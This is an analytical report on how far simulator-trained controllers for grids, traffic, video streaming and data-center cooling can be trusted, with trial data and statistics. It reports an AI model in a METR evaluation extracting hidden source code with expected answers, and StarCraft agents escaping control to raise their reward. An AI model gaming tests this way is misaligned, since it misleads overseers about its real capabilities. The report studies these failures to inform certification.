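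*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes agents trained by reinforcement learning to command armies in the video game StarCraft II. The agents learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. The game's own fairly competent program then took over, and the reward went up. A grid test would have the same loophole if a controller kept earning credit after a fallback had taken over. The tester can close it by counting each handover as a failure.

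Simulators fitted to data are especially easy to exploit, because their errors are largest where the data are sparse. In *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) alternated between fitting a neural network to a simulated robot's recorded movements and improving a policy inside that network. On the harder tasks, the policy moved toward regions with too little data, where the network's errors made it look good. The policy then failed badly in the physics simulator that the network was imitating, so quirks of real hardware cannot explain the result. The same could happen to a controller trained in a learned grid model such as GridFM, even if the model has matched a year of ordinary operating data.

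### The evidence from infrastructure

Documented cases of a grid, water, building or network controller exploiting a specific simulator bug are hard to find. They may exist in unpublished project files, since developers have little reason to publish a bug they have fixed. *A Lightweight Calibrated Simulation Enabling Efficient Offline Learning for Optimal Control* (2023), which presents a simulator matched to one real building, cautions that reinforcement learning agents are "prone to learning false patterns from the simulator". *Active Reinforcement Learning for Robust Building Control* (2023) trained heating and cooling controllers in a coarse version of the simulator EnergyPlus and tested them in a finer one. Two methods did about equally well in the coarse version, but one did better than the other in the finer version. The paper suggests that the coarse version may contain an attractive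 solution that the finer one lacks.

Better measurements come from road traffic and a virtual power plant, which is a group of solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles and cooling systems that one controller coordinates. In *LLM-Based Hierarchical Coordinated Control with Continuation-Aware Policy Learning* (2026), He, Gao and colleagues trained controllers for both in fast, simplified simulators and tested them, without further training, in more detailed ones. The traffic controllers regulate eight on-ramps of an expressway in Changchun, China. Each figure is an average over five runs of 300 test scenarios.

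| Controller | Vehicles served: training simulator → second simulator | Loss | Power plant cost in yuan: training simulator → second simulator | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 16,295 → 15,593 | 4.31% | 31,954 → 34,172 | 6.94% |
| End-to-end reinforcement learning | 17,439 → 15,679 | 10.09% | 33,785 → 37,816 | 11.94% |
| Reinforcement learning above conventional controllers | 17,044 → 16,132 | 5.35% | 30,685 → 33,515 | 9.23% |
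| Language model above conventional controllers | 17,286 → 16,625 | 3.82% | 30,942 → 32,679 | 5.62% |

The end-to-end controller, which sets every ramp or device directly, served the most vehicles of the four controllers in the training simulator, 7 percent more than the conventional controller. In the second simulator, it served about half a percent more than the conventional controller and ranked third. A certifier with access only to the training simulator would have ranked it first.

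Only part of the 10 percent loss should count as exploitation. The conventional controllers also lost 4 and 7 percent, because the detailed simulators include merging traffic, wire losses and voltage limits that make the task harder for any controller. The extra loss of five or six percentage points better measures how far the end-to-end controllers depended on their training simulators. In the power plant, the end-to-end controller already cost more than the conventional one before the switch, so it had no false advantage to lose.

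The power plant experiment also recorded a likely cause. Its training simulator treats the network as a single point, so no line can overload. In the detailed simulator, the end-to-end controller requested settings that would have broken a voltage or line limit in about 27 of the 144 five-minute steps of each run, compared with 9 for the conventional controller. The simulator scaled these requests back before they took effect. The reinforcement learning coordinator in the table's third row cost less than the conventional controller in both simulators but ran into the limits slightly more often, in 11 steps. He and colleagues attribute part of its advantage to operating closer to the limits.

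On the expressway, the end-to-end controller's ramp queues were 52 percent longer than the conventional controller's and spilled back onto surface streets more than twice as often. This resulted from a flaw in the score, which counted vehicles served but ignored waiting time, so a perfect simulator would not have corrected it.

Both detailed test systems are still simulators. The researchers also fitted the simplified traffic model to the detailed one before training, so the two matched more closely than a model and a real road might. The researchers' own method, the language model coordinator, lost less performance than even the conventional controllers. A controller trained in a simulator therefore does not always transfer worse than a fixed one.

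### Why a pass in the training simulator is weak evidence

Developers usually test a finished controller on scenarios that it did not encounter in training. This is a useful check, but it corrects only one of two errors. Let J be a controller's true score. A test reports

J + b + n,

where n is the luck of the scenarios drawn and b is the simulator's error for this particular controller. Training favours controllers for which n and b are both high. Fresh scenarios replace the lucky n with a new one that averages zero, but b stays the same because the simulator is the same.

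Statisticians have studied the first error most. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) explains that an evaluation is too favourable if it uses the same data the analyst used to choose the policy, even when the prediction errors average zero. The usual remedy is to hold some data back for evaluation. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) tests a version of this, repeatedly learning a policy from part of the data and evaluating it on the rest. Held-out data from the real system are independent evidence, but held-out scenarios from the training simulator contain the same wrong relay threshold as the training scenarios.

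Kurutach and colleagues tried this kind of check, stopping training when the policy no longer improved from starting states they had set aside. They found it insufficient because the learned model "tends to make consistent mistakes". *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that optimization can systematically exploit a model's errors even when the model is highly accurate on its training data.

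General-purpose AI agents, which some developers propose for grid work, can also exploit the test bench itself. In June, METR (2026), an organization that measures the abilities of AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks unrelated to the grid. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR estimated how long a task, measured in human working time, the model could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR does not regard any of these figures as robust. A certifier who tests such an agent in a simulated control room would need to define cheating in advance and search the logs for it.

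### Ensembles, penalties and second simulators

An ensemble is a set of models used together to keep a controller from exploiting the errors of any single one. Kurutach and colleagues trained several neural networks on the same data, each with different initial weights and a different order of training examples. A randomly chosen network computed each simulated step. After every five updates to the controller, the researchers checked how many of the networks showed it improving, and they ended the round of training soon after that share fell below 70 percent. They report that their method performed as well as the best methods without a learned model, with a hundredth of the data.

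A certifier would want a stricter rule. With five models, a 70 percent threshold lets training continue while the controller gets worse in one of them, and that one may be the closest to the real grid. Ensembles can also miss errors that all their models share. Networks trained on the same data tend to give different predictions where the data are sparse, which is a useful warning. But if a relay never operated in any of the recordings, all the networks may predict with high confidence that the plant stays connected.

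Developers can also make the controller pay for entering uncertain territory by changing the reward to

r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u measures how much the models disagree about the result of action a in state s, and λ sets the price. In the solar plant example, the penalty might keep the voltage below 107 percent, where there are recordings, at the cost of some of the energy saving. *Beating the Winner's Curse* uses a related method for policies learned from data, trading a policy's estimated benefit against the strength of the statistical evidence that it beats the current one. Such penalties help in ordinary operation, where the controller can choose to stay in familiar conditions. In an emergency that began elsewhere, every available action may be uncertain, and the penalty then gives little guidance. It also depends on u, which inherits the ensemble's blind spot.

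A second simulator, built by different people, can expose errors that the first one's developers never suspected. Results from He and colleagues show that it can reverse a ranking. The more independent the two simulators are, the more confidence the second one adds. Suppose each simulator misses one dangerous behaviour in ten. Together they would miss only one in a hundred if their misses were independent, but about one in twelve if four-fifths of the first simulator's misses came from data that the two share.

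Separately written simulators can share an error if they use the same data. This is a realistic risk on power grids, where NERC found that ride-through thresholds in the interconnection-wide model matched the owners' model files far more often than they matched the settings in the field. Two teams that both used the owners' files could therefore agree on the wrong threshold. The second team needs its own source for such settings, preferably records from the site.

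A second simulator also loses its independence if developers use it to choose a controller. If they submit 20 equally good versions and keep the highest scorer, the simulator's random errors will inflate the winning score by nearly 1.9 standard deviations on average. A certifier can limit this by withholding the simulator from developers, restricting the number of submissions and reporting only pass or fail. Each result still reveals some information, so the certifier would occasionally have to replace the simulator or update it with new field recordings.

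## Field trials of controllers trained in simulation

A field trial runs a controller trained in simulation on the real system, so it measures the sim-to-real gap directly, including effects nobody thought to model. A second simulator can't do this because even an independent one is still a model. One of the largest field trials of this kind was in video streaming, where a bad decision freezes a viewer's picture for a few seconds.

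### The Puffer trial

Researchers at Stanford University built Puffer, a free website that streams live television. Its server cuts each programme into chunks of about two seconds and encodes every chunk in ten versions, from small and blurry to large and sharp. A controller chooses which version of each chunk to send. The viewer's browser buffers up to 15 seconds of video, and the picture freezes when the buffer runs empty. A larger version looks better but takes longer to arrive, so it can cause a freeze if the connection slows down.

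*Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomized trial on the video-streaming site Puffer. The site assigned a controller to each visit at random, and viewers did not know which one they had. In about a year, Puffer streamed 38.6 years of video to 63,508 users. The main comparison ran for roughly eight months of 2019 and included 637,189 streams with 13.1 years of data.

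| Controller | How its developers built it | Time stalled | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | Learned predictor, trained on Puffer's own data, with a conventional planner | 0.13% | 16.64 dB |
| MPC | Conventional planner with a simple speed forecast | 0.22% | 16.61 dB |
| Buffer-based control | Fixed rule: a fuller buffer allows larger chunks | 0.19% | 16.56 dB |
| Pensieve | Reinforcement learning in a simulator | 0.17% | 16.26 dB |
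| Robust MPC | Conventional planner with a cautious speed forecast | 0.12% | 16.01 dB |

Pensieve's developers reported gains of 12 to 25 percent over earlier methods. On Puffer, Pensieve delivered worse picture quality than the simple buffer rule, and its small advantage in stalls could be due to chance. Only 4 percent of streams stalled, so even with at least 2.5 years of video per controller, the 95 percent confidence interval on each stall figure extended 13 to 21 percent in either direction. Other learned network controllers have had similar trouble. According to Yan and colleagues, the Remy family of controllers, which regulates how fast computers send data, did well in simulation but gave inconsistent results on real networks.

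The comparison was not entirely fair because Pensieve maximized the number of bits sent per second, while the other controllers received a direct measure of picture quality. The researchers could not change this. Some of Pensieve's deficit therefore comes from its objective rather than its simulator.

A test with two copies of Fugu separates these causes better. Fugu uses machine learning only to predict how long a chunk of a given size will take to arrive, which the server can check moments later. A neural network assigns a probability to each of 21 ranges of arrival time. The planner then looks five chunks ahead and maximizes the expected sum of

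Q(K) − λ|Q(K) − Q(K′)| − μ · max(T − B, 0),

where Q(K) is the picture quality of chunk K, K′ is the chunk before it, T is the arrival time and B is the number of seconds of video in the buffer. The last term penalizes stalls, and μ is a hundred times as large as λ.

The preprint *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2019) reports a field trial of a copy of Fugu trained in an emulator. The emulator ran the real server and browser software but replaced the internet between them with a program that imposed a fixed delay and replayed recorded broadband speeds. This copy did far worse in the field than every other controller, including the Fugu trained on Puffer's data. The two copies had the same design and objective, so the emulator is the likely cause.

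Field results need scrutiny too. The preprint reported that Fugu's viewers spent 10 to 20 percent more time on the site. The final paper, which used more data and corrected analysis software, reported an increase of 5 to 9 percent.

Puffer also provides some evidence that a controller left unchanged after approval does not always become outdated quickly. The researchers retrained Fugu every day but kept a copy they had frozen in February 2019. *On Sample Selection for Continual Learning* (2024) reports that, over almost three years, the retrained version had only 0.17 percent better picture quality and 4.17 percent less stalled time than the frozen copy. But video streaming does not go through changes like the replacement of a grid's large generators with inverters, and Yan and colleagues could not rule out that Fugu would one day fail on an unfamiliar network.

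### Why replaying recordings misleads

Training on recordings from the place where the controller will run does not solve the problem. When Yan and colleagues retrained one of the algorithms on connection speeds recorded at Puffer itself, the algorithm performed about as well as before. One weakness of such training is that a recorded speed depends partly on the controller that was running at the time.

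Suppose a connection can carry 8 megabits per second, but every chunk also takes 0.2 seconds to get going. A chunk of S megabits then arrives after

T = 0.2 + S/8 seconds.

When a controller sends video in chunks of 0.5 megabits and each takes 0.26 seconds to arrive, the log shows a speed of 1.9 megabits per second. A developer then replays this log to test a controller that sends chunks of 8 megabits. The simulator divides 8 by 1.9 and predicts that each chunk will take 4.2 seconds. Because a chunk contains two seconds of video, the simulated buffer drains and the picture freezes. On the real connection, each chunk would have arrived in 1.2 seconds and the buffer would have filled, so the developer rejects a controller that works. A log recorded with large chunks has the opposite bias and makes small chunks look faster than they are.

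The same error can occur on a power grid. A log of voltages from a neighbourhood line includes the effects of every tap change the old controller made. If a developer replays those voltages to a new controller, the new controller's tap changes do not affect the next reading. Replaying customers' demand and recomputing the voltages is better, and Grid2Op works this way, reading demand from a data file. But many appliances draw less power when the voltage falls, and nearby plants also respond to voltage, so even recorded demand depends slightly on the controller that was in charge. Replay is safest for inputs the controller cannot influence, such as sunshine.

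*CausalSim* (Alomar, 2022) presents a way to remove much of this bias. The method starts with a randomized trial of several existing controllers. Because the controllers were assigned at random, the underlying connections should be similar in every group, so systematic differences in the recorded speeds must come from the controllers. CausalSim uses these differences to separate the state of the connection from the controller's influence, then simulates how the same connection would have responded to a new controller. On real and synthetic data, including more than ten months from Puffer, it reduced simulation errors by an average of 53 percent compared with an expert-designed simulator and 61 percent compared with a standard learned one. But it needs a field trial first, and most grid operators have only ever run one controller at a time on a given piece of equipment.

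### Balloons, plasmas and particle beams

Controllers trained in simulation have also worked on real machines. Loon, a sister company of Google, flew balloons in the stratosphere to provide internet access. The balloons could not steer sideways, but they could rise or sink into winds that carried them back toward their stations. In a 2020 paper in *Nature*, Bellemare and colleagues described a controller they had trained by reinforcement learning on historical winds, with random disturbances added to represent errors in the wind data. Replaying historical winds was valid because a balloon does not change the wind. In a 39-day controlled experiment over the Pacific, the controller kept balloons near their stations better than Loon's previous algorithm did.

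A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion device that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an experiment in which DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a controller in a tokamak simulator and then tested it on the real device. The controller read magnetic measurements and set the voltages of the control coils. Degrave and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2022 that it held the plasma in a variety of shapes without further training on the machine. They had designed the training to keep the controller away from plasma states that the simulator represented poorly. This resembles penalizing a controller for entering states where the model is uncertain, except that physicists decided where the model was weak.

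Particle accelerators are a third success. In a survey, Anzalone (2026), *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics*, calls accelerator control the field's most mature use of the method, with learned controllers already running on real machines. One common task is beam steering, in which magnets along the beam pipe push the particles back toward the centre. For small corrections, the shift in the beam's position is nearly

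Δx = R · Δθ,

where Δθ lists the changes in the magnets' settings and R is a matrix of responses. Operators can measure R by nudging one magnet at a time and recording how the beam moves. Even so, Anzalone lists sim-to-real transfer and safety among the open problems, and notes that other optimization methods remain competitive for many tasks.

These projects had advantages that a national grid lacks. Physicists know the equations for a plasma's magnetic field and a beam's path well, and they can measure most of what the equations don't determine. Grid engineers know their network equations equally well, but they can't derive the relay settings of a thousand solar plants from them. Loon could compare controllers on several balloons in the same season, and a tokamak crew can repeat a failed experiment the same day. A country has only one grid, and no two emergencies on it are alike. A balloon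 that drifts off station or a plasma that escapes control on a small research machine wastes some time and money, but a mistake on the grid can cut off power to a city.

Failure can be serious in a scientific experiment and tolerable in infrastructure, however. Losing control of the plasma in a much larger tokamak could damage the machine, while a utility might well tolerate a failed experiment on one short power line with a conventional controller ready to take over.

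### Methods for narrowing the gap

One way to make a controller depend less on its simulator's errors is to correct the simulator through system identification. Engineers disturb the real system in a known way, such as by opening hydrants in a water network, and adjust the model's parameters until its predictions fit the recorded response. On a power line, a change ΔQ in an inverter's reactive power shifts the voltage V by approximately ΔV = X · ΔQ / V, where X is the line's reactance. A known step in reactive power therefore gives an estimate of X, and repeating the step averages out the noise. The test can only identify parameters that affect the recorded response, so it cannot locate a relay threshold that the voltage never reaches.

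In domain randomization, the developer leaves the parameters uncertain and trains on many versions of the simulator at once. The training program maximizes the average score

E[J(θ; ξ)],

where θ stands for the controller's weights and each training run draws new parameters ξ from a range that the developer chose. Take the voltage controller from earlier, which became unstable when its readings arrived two minutes late. If training includes delays of up to two minutes, gains above 0.62 produce growing swings in some of the runs and lose reward, so the controller may settle on a gain of 0.5. This works more slowly than necessary when readings arrive on time, but it is stable over the whole range. If a real outage delays the readings by five minutes, the highest stable gain is 0.28, and the controller fails in a way that no training run contained.

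Domain adaptation uses recordings from the real system to make the two environments look alike. One form trains a neural network to convert simulated and real measurements into a common set of features, which the controller then uses as its input. Another, called grounded action transformation, alters the controller's actions inside the simulator. A developer first fits a model f to recordings of how the real system responds, then replaces each simulated action a in state s with an action a′ for which

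m(s, a′) ≈ f(s, a),

where m is the response that the simulator computes. If real inverters deliver only 80 percent of the reactive power that a controller requests, the transformation scales every simulated request by 0.8, and the controller learns to ask for more. The developer needs recordings of actions similar to those that the new controller will take, and a utility may not have any.

### How well the methods work on traffic signals

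*Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee et al., 2026) compares 18 such methods on traffic lights. The researchers trained controllers in one simulator and tested them in a second that stood in for the real world, so the results include no field measurements. The ten road networks came from five places in the United States, Germany and China. The researchers first adjusted the vehicle models until the two simulators agreed, then introduced one type of difference at a time, in 33 settings. Each method could use up to 100 trial runs in the second simulator.

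| What differed in the second simulator | Effect of the methods |
|---|---|
| Signal changes took effect 20 to 60 seconds late | Large and reliable improvement from predicting the traffic at the later moment |
| Traffic rules forbade some signal changes | Reliable improvement, especially with a filter that blocks forbidden changes |
| Sensors were noisy, broken or short-sighted | Mixed; with broken sensors, even the best method could do worse than none |
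| Drivers' behaviour, vehicle loads or the weather changed | Mixed |
| The city also cared about emissions, safety or fairness | One method of three improved matters, and the other two made them worse |

Every type of difference made the untreated controllers worse. Delays did the most damage but were among the easiest to correct, so the size of a gap was a poor guide to whether a method could close it. Training with the delay alone helped little. The successful methods predicted the state of the traffic when the delayed action would take effect. For the voltage controller with two-minute-old readings, the equivalent would be to subtract the corrections it has already sent that do not yet show in its measurements.

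For types of difference other than delays and forbidden changes, no method helped on every network and setting. On the least congested network, the best method brought no improvement, and some settings were worse than without it. These results probably overstate the methods' benefits, because Al Rafi and colleagues reported the best few versions of each controller and never combined two types of difference, though they would occur together in a real city.

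A certifier therefore can't give a controller much credit just because its developer used domain randomization or adaptation. The same method might help on one network and hurt on another, and the developer can only find out which by measuring the result on the target system.

### A perfect model with an imperfect camera

Zhou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a controller to play Breakout, a video game in which a paddle keeps a ball in the air. In the simulated version, the controller received each image directly from the game, which paused until the controller responded. In the physical version, the controller played through real hardware. A camera filmed the screen of a second computer, an electronic device imitated a keyboard, and the game ran without pausing. The hardware cost less than $400, not counting the computers.

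The researchers scored each controller as

(controller's score − random play) / (average human − random play),

so that 0 is no better than random key presses and 1 matches an average person. The simulation-trained controller scored 11.6 in simulation and 0.02 on the physical system. A controller that trained on the physical system for the same ten million steps reached 0.49, but its training took 19 days instead of about seven hours.

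In an intermediate version, the researchers added only the camera, and the game still waited for each action. The simulation-trained controller scored less than 0.01. The simulation modeled the game without error, because the same program ran in both cases. The controller failed because the camera's picture was slightly darker, blurred and distorted. A certifier who had checked only whether the simulator computed the ball's path correctly would have found nothing wrong.

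Training on the real hardware did not make the controllers robust either. When the researchers shifted the cropped camera image by five pixels, the hardware-trained controller's score fell from 0.49 to 0.02.

The experiment covers one game and one standard algorithm, without domain randomization or any other method for narrowing the gap. Grid controllers usually read numbers, which, unlike images, cannot blur, but they could still receive a voltage in the wrong units or a reading from the wrong substation. A hardware-in-the-loop test that includes the real sensors and data links is a good way to find such faults before a controller is deployed.

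### What carries over to a transmission grid

None of these studies involved a transmission grid. Zhou and colleagues cite two surveys of reinforcement learning for connected devices, including power grids, which concluded that most work relied on simulated data and that real deployment remained a major challenge. Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026) write in a survey of mobile networks, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN*, that controllers trained in simulation need monitoring in operation and a way to return to an earlier version.

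The streaming results show that a controller that outperforms others in simulation can lose that advantage in service, even when capable people have trained it, and that the loss may not be visible in the simulation. They do not imply that a learned grid controller would fail. Fugu's design may be more applicable to power grids than its performance figures are. A utility could likewise limit machine learning to forecasts that it can compare with measurements a few minutes later, and leave the decisions to a conventional controller.

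Repeating Puffer's trial on a transmission grid would be much harder. Puffer randomly assigned hundreds of thousands of separate streams, but everyone on a synchronized grid shares the same frequency and many of the same disturbances. An operator could instead alternate two controllers from week to week. Differences in energy losses or everyday voltage deviations might show up within months, because every hour supplies data.

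Blackouts are too rare for this. The western North American grid had about five a year of at least 100 MW. Suppose a new controller would reduce that to four. After T years under each controller, the expected difference is T blackouts, while chance alone produces a standard deviation of about √(5T + 4T) = 3√T. The difference reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, 1.96 standard deviations, when

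T = (1.96 × 3)² ≈ 35 years.

The operator would have to alternate the two controllers for about 70 years, on a grid that stayed the same throughout.

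## Google DeepMind's data center cooling control

The best-known learned controller in an industrial plant cools Google's data centers. Google developed it with DeepMind, a London AI company it acquired in 2014. The controller is meant to save energy, and energy savings are much quicker to measure than prevented blackouts.

Servers turn almost all their electricity into heat. Water carries the heat to cooling towers, where part of the water evaporates and cools the rest. In warm or humid weather, refrigeration machines called chillers do some of the cooling. The controller chooses settings such as water temperatures and the number of pumps, towers and chillers to run. Running the tower fans faster, for example, uses more power but gives the chillers colder water, so the chillers use less power.

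### Predicting the energy overhead

Data center engineers measure energy overhead by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy used by the whole building divided by the energy used by its computing equipment. Google's average was 1.12 in 2013, so for every 100 units of energy used for computing, its buildings used another 12 for cooling, electrical losses and other overhead.

According to Kava's *Better data centers through machine learning* (2014), Google engineer Jim Gao began modelling PUE as a side project. Gao's *Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization* describes the resulting neural network, which predicts PUE from 19 inputs, including server load, weather and the number of chillers running. He used 184,435 records taken five minutes apart, covering about two years of operation. On records kept out of training, the prediction was off by 0.004 on average, which is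 0.4 percent of a PUE of 1.1 but 4 percent of the 0.1 that represents overhead.

The test was also easier than it looks, because Gao shuffled the records before setting 30 percent of them aside. About nine in ten test records therefore had a training record from five minutes before or after, and the network mostly had to fill small gaps between conditions in its training data. Its error grew at PUE values above 1.14, where records were scarce.

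He also checked a prediction on the plant itself. The network predicted that warming the water supplied to the server floor by 3°F would lower PUE by about 0.005. Google ran the plant with the warmer water for three weeks and compared it with 18 months at the old setting, using only periods with similar weather and server load. PUE was about 0.005 lower when the cooling towers worked alone, and no lower when the chillers were also running. This is a single comparison, but it tested the effect of changing a setting, which the shuffled records could not do.

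### From advice to direct control

By 2016, the model had become a system that recommended settings to operators. In *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, Evans and Gao (2016) describe three groups of neural networks. One predicted future PUE, and the other two predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that a recommended action would stay within operating limits. The networks simulated the plant, but DeepMind had trained them on sensor records instead of building them from physics.

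DeepMind then tested the recommendations in a live data center by switching them on and off. It published a graph of one "typical day", on which PUE fell when the recommendations started and rose when they stopped. Evans and Gao report a 40 percent cut in cooling energy, which reduced the PUE overhead by 15 percent. If the site started from Google's average PUE of 1.12, that saved about 1.6 percent of the building's electricity. Testing on the real plant avoids simulator error, but one day chosen by the developer is weak evidence for an average saving. The announcement also describes the saving both as "up to" 40 percent and as a consistent 40 percent.

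Later accounts have exaggerated the figures. Data Centre Magazine (2026) reports a 15 percent improvement in PUE itself across Google's global fleet. That would lower a PUE of 1.12 to 0.95, which is impossible because PUE is a building's total energy use divided by the energy used by the computers inside it.

Operators found the recommendations useful but too much work to carry out by hand. In 2018, Google let the software control the cooling directly at several data centers. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe the cycle:

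1. Every five minutes, software in the cloud takes a snapshot of readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict the energy use and temperatures that would follow from different combinations of settings.
3. The software discards combinations with uncertain predictions and those that break the operators' safety limits.
4. It sends the combination with the lowest predicted energy use to the data center.
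5. The local control system checks these settings against its own limits and then applies them.
6. If the AI controller violates a safety limit anyway, the plant switches automatically to a neutral state. Operators can also return to the conventional rules at any time, and the handover is gradual to avoid sudden changes.

The local check protects the plant against a fault in the cloud software or a corrupted message. It protects less well against a wrong prediction, because each setting can be within its permitted range while the combination slowly overheats a room. Monitoring has to catch that case early enough for someone to respond.

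Google confined the controller to a narrower operating range than it could have used. Even so, Gamble and Gao report that its energy savings per unit of cooling grew from 12 percent to about 30 percent in nine months, measured against the plants' performance before AI control. This is weaker evidence than switching the controller on and off, because weather, server load and equipment can also change between the two periods. Mustafa Suleyman, then DeepMind's head of applied AI, said that "to the best of our knowledge" it was the first autonomous industrial control system at this scale, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

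### Learning from a few hours of exploration

*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018) describes how another Google team controlled the air on a server floor with a different approach, based on a few hours of experiments on the live plant. The team's software made random but safe changes to fan speeds and water flow, and fitted a linear model to the results. As *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) explains, the controller used this model to plan a sequence of actions and replanned at every step, which limited the effect of model errors. Lazic and colleagues report that it kept conditions safe and was more efficient than the existing controllers, which used standard feedback rules.

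It also did better than controllers based on data without exploration, according to a summary in the University of Waterloo's *Data center cooling using model predictive control*. A small invented example shows why such data can mislead. Let Tₜ be the number of degrees by which a room exceeds its target, and uₜ the extra fan speed, with

Tₜ₊₁ = aTₜ + buₜ.

If the old controller always set uₜ = 2Tₜ, every record satisfies

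Tₜ₊₁ = (a + 2b)Tₜ.

Suppose the excess shrinks by 40 percent at each step, so that a + 2b = 0.6. The records then fit a model with a = 1 and b = −0.2, in which the fans do all the cooling, as well as they fit one with a = 0.6 and b = 0, in which the fans do none. A controller trained in the second model would turn off the extra fan speed to save power, and the room would stay hot if the first model is true. More records from the same controller would not show which model is true, but a few random changes in fan speed would, because the temperature responds to them only if b is not zero.

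The same problem can affect a digital twin of a power grid or water network if developers fit it to years of operation under one fixed rule. The twin may predict ordinary days very well but mispredict the effects of a new controller's actions.

### Trials in two commercial facilities

DeepMind ran into this problem when it applied its method outside Google. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) describes trials with Trane, a company that provides building management systems. The trials took place at a chiller plant serving several university buildings and at a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

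The team had no accurate simulator of either plant, and less than a year of records from the conventional controller. Neural networks trained on those records often made predictions that didn't depend on the control actions at all, yet the predictions scored well. The team therefore wrote tests based on engineering knowledge. In one test, the model had to predict how energy use would change if only one chiller were running instead of two, and the prediction had to agree with what engineers knew about the plant. These tests became the main basis for deciding whether to deploy a new model. The team also stopped training on the conventional controller's records, although it had about ten times as many of those as records from its own controller.

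The controller considered roughly 100,000 combinations of settings every five minutes. Ten networks predicted the consequences of each, and their disagreement σ measured the uncertainty. A combination stayed in the running only if, for each limited sensor reading,

μ_c + σ_c ≤ limit,

where μ_c is the average prediction. Among the remaining combinations, the controller normally chose the one with the lowest μ_E + σ_E, where E is energy use. Five percent of the time, it tried a promising but uncertain combination instead, to gather better data. The team retrained the networks every day.

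The software had to meet 59 limits on the settings and 24 on sensor readings. It could guarantee that the settings stayed within their limits, but it could keep the readings within theirs only if its predictions were right. When no combination of settings met all the limits, or when a reading exceeded its limit by more than a set tolerance, the conventional controller took over. DeepMind and Trane could also turn AI control off by hand, and someone at Trane then had to flip a switch before it could resume.

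Each trial lasted three months. The AI and conventional controllers ran the plant on alternate days. The team excluded the first two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The AI controller used about 9 percent less energy at the university and 13 percent less at the other building, and it stayed within the limits about as often as the conventional one. Trane had tuned the conventional controller beforehand, so the savings at a typical plant might be larger.

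This is the best comparison in the series, but the controller changed during the trials. The team retrained the networks, corrected software faults and relaxed limits that proved too strict, and it could not separate the effects of these changes. The trials therefore did not measure the performance of any frozen copy of the controller that a certifier might approve.

Savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy demand. Luo and colleagues suggest that the controller has fewer useful choices when equipment is running near full capacity. The trials took place between the hot and cold seasons, so they provide limited evidence about the most demanding days.

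The controller learned to compensate for a faulty sensor. The supply water could be no warmer than 45°F, but one chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher than the main supply thermometer. The controller learned to set that chiller to 47°F, which produced water at 45°F and saved energy. Routine maintenance can invalidate a learned controller's earlier test results. If a technician had recalibrated this thermometer, the same setting would have produced water at 47°F until the networks relearned the relationship or the fallback intervened.

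### How DeepMind used simulation

DeepMind later built a research simulator of a cooling plant, based mainly on physics. Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*, compared its equations with records from a large commercial facility. The simulator correctly showed that two chillers use less power than one when demand is high. The researchers call their accuracy checks "not exhaustive" and leave the transfer of controllers to a real plant for future work. The simulator needs about ten seconds to compute five minutes of operation, so a simulated year takes 12 days. The researchers trained three algorithms in it on four simple tasks, such as choosing how many chillers to run, and only one learned the best policy on all of them.

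| Work | Source of training data | Test on the real plant | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao | Two years of records | Three weeks at a new setting, against 18 months at the old one | PUE lower by about 0.005, as predicted |
| Evans and Gao | Historical records | Recommendations on and off; one day shown | 40% less cooling energy |
| Gamble and Gao | Growing set of plant records | Comparison with the period before AI control | 12%, later about 30%, less energy per unit of cooling |
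| Lazic and colleagues | A few hours of exploration | Comparison with existing controllers | More efficient operation |
| Luo and colleagues | Mainly the AI controller's own operation | Alternate days for three months | 9% and 13% less energy |

Every result in the table comes from people who worked for Google, DeepMind or Trane. Luo and colleagues explain their method well enough for outsiders to judge it, but recalculating the savings would require the plants' logs. Much less is public about Google's own data centers. Evans and Gao promised a publication on how the 2016 system worked. Ten years later, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the Trane trials as reinforcement learning, but it does not count the data center system unless a public primary source establishes that the system is more than predictive control. Luo and colleagues, however, state that the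 Trane and data center systems use a similar core algorithm.

Google appears to have published no comparable results since 2022, and its equipment has changed. In a July 2026 Network World Q&A, Google's Mark Lohmeyer said that the company's latest computing systems all use liquid cooling. Savings measured in 2016 or 2018 may not apply to those systems.

### The talks with National Grid

DeepMind hoped to apply its methods to the power grid. In March 2017, it was in early talks with National Grid, which then balanced Britain's electricity supply and demand, according to Environment+Energy Leader's *DeepMind and National Grid in Talks to Use AI* (2017). DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said it would be "amazing" to save 10 percent of the country's energy use through optimization alone. The cooling results gave little support for such a large figure, since the 40 percent saving applied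 only to a small part of a building's consumption. In City AM's *Google's DeepMind is in talks with National Grid to apply artificial intelligence*, a DeepMind spokesperson described a more modest possible use, predicting peaks in supply and demand. The talks do not appear to have led to a system in service.

NESO, the public body that has taken over the balancing role, now works with Tapestry, another team at Google's parent company, Alphabet. NESO's *The Volta programme* describes their project to improve the instructions that the control room sends to power stations, wind farms and batteries. The planned results are a system design, a development roadmap and a mock-up of the interface. NESO has a separate verification and validation project with the Smith Institute, which would give it an assessment from outside the development team.

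### How far the case carries over to grids and water

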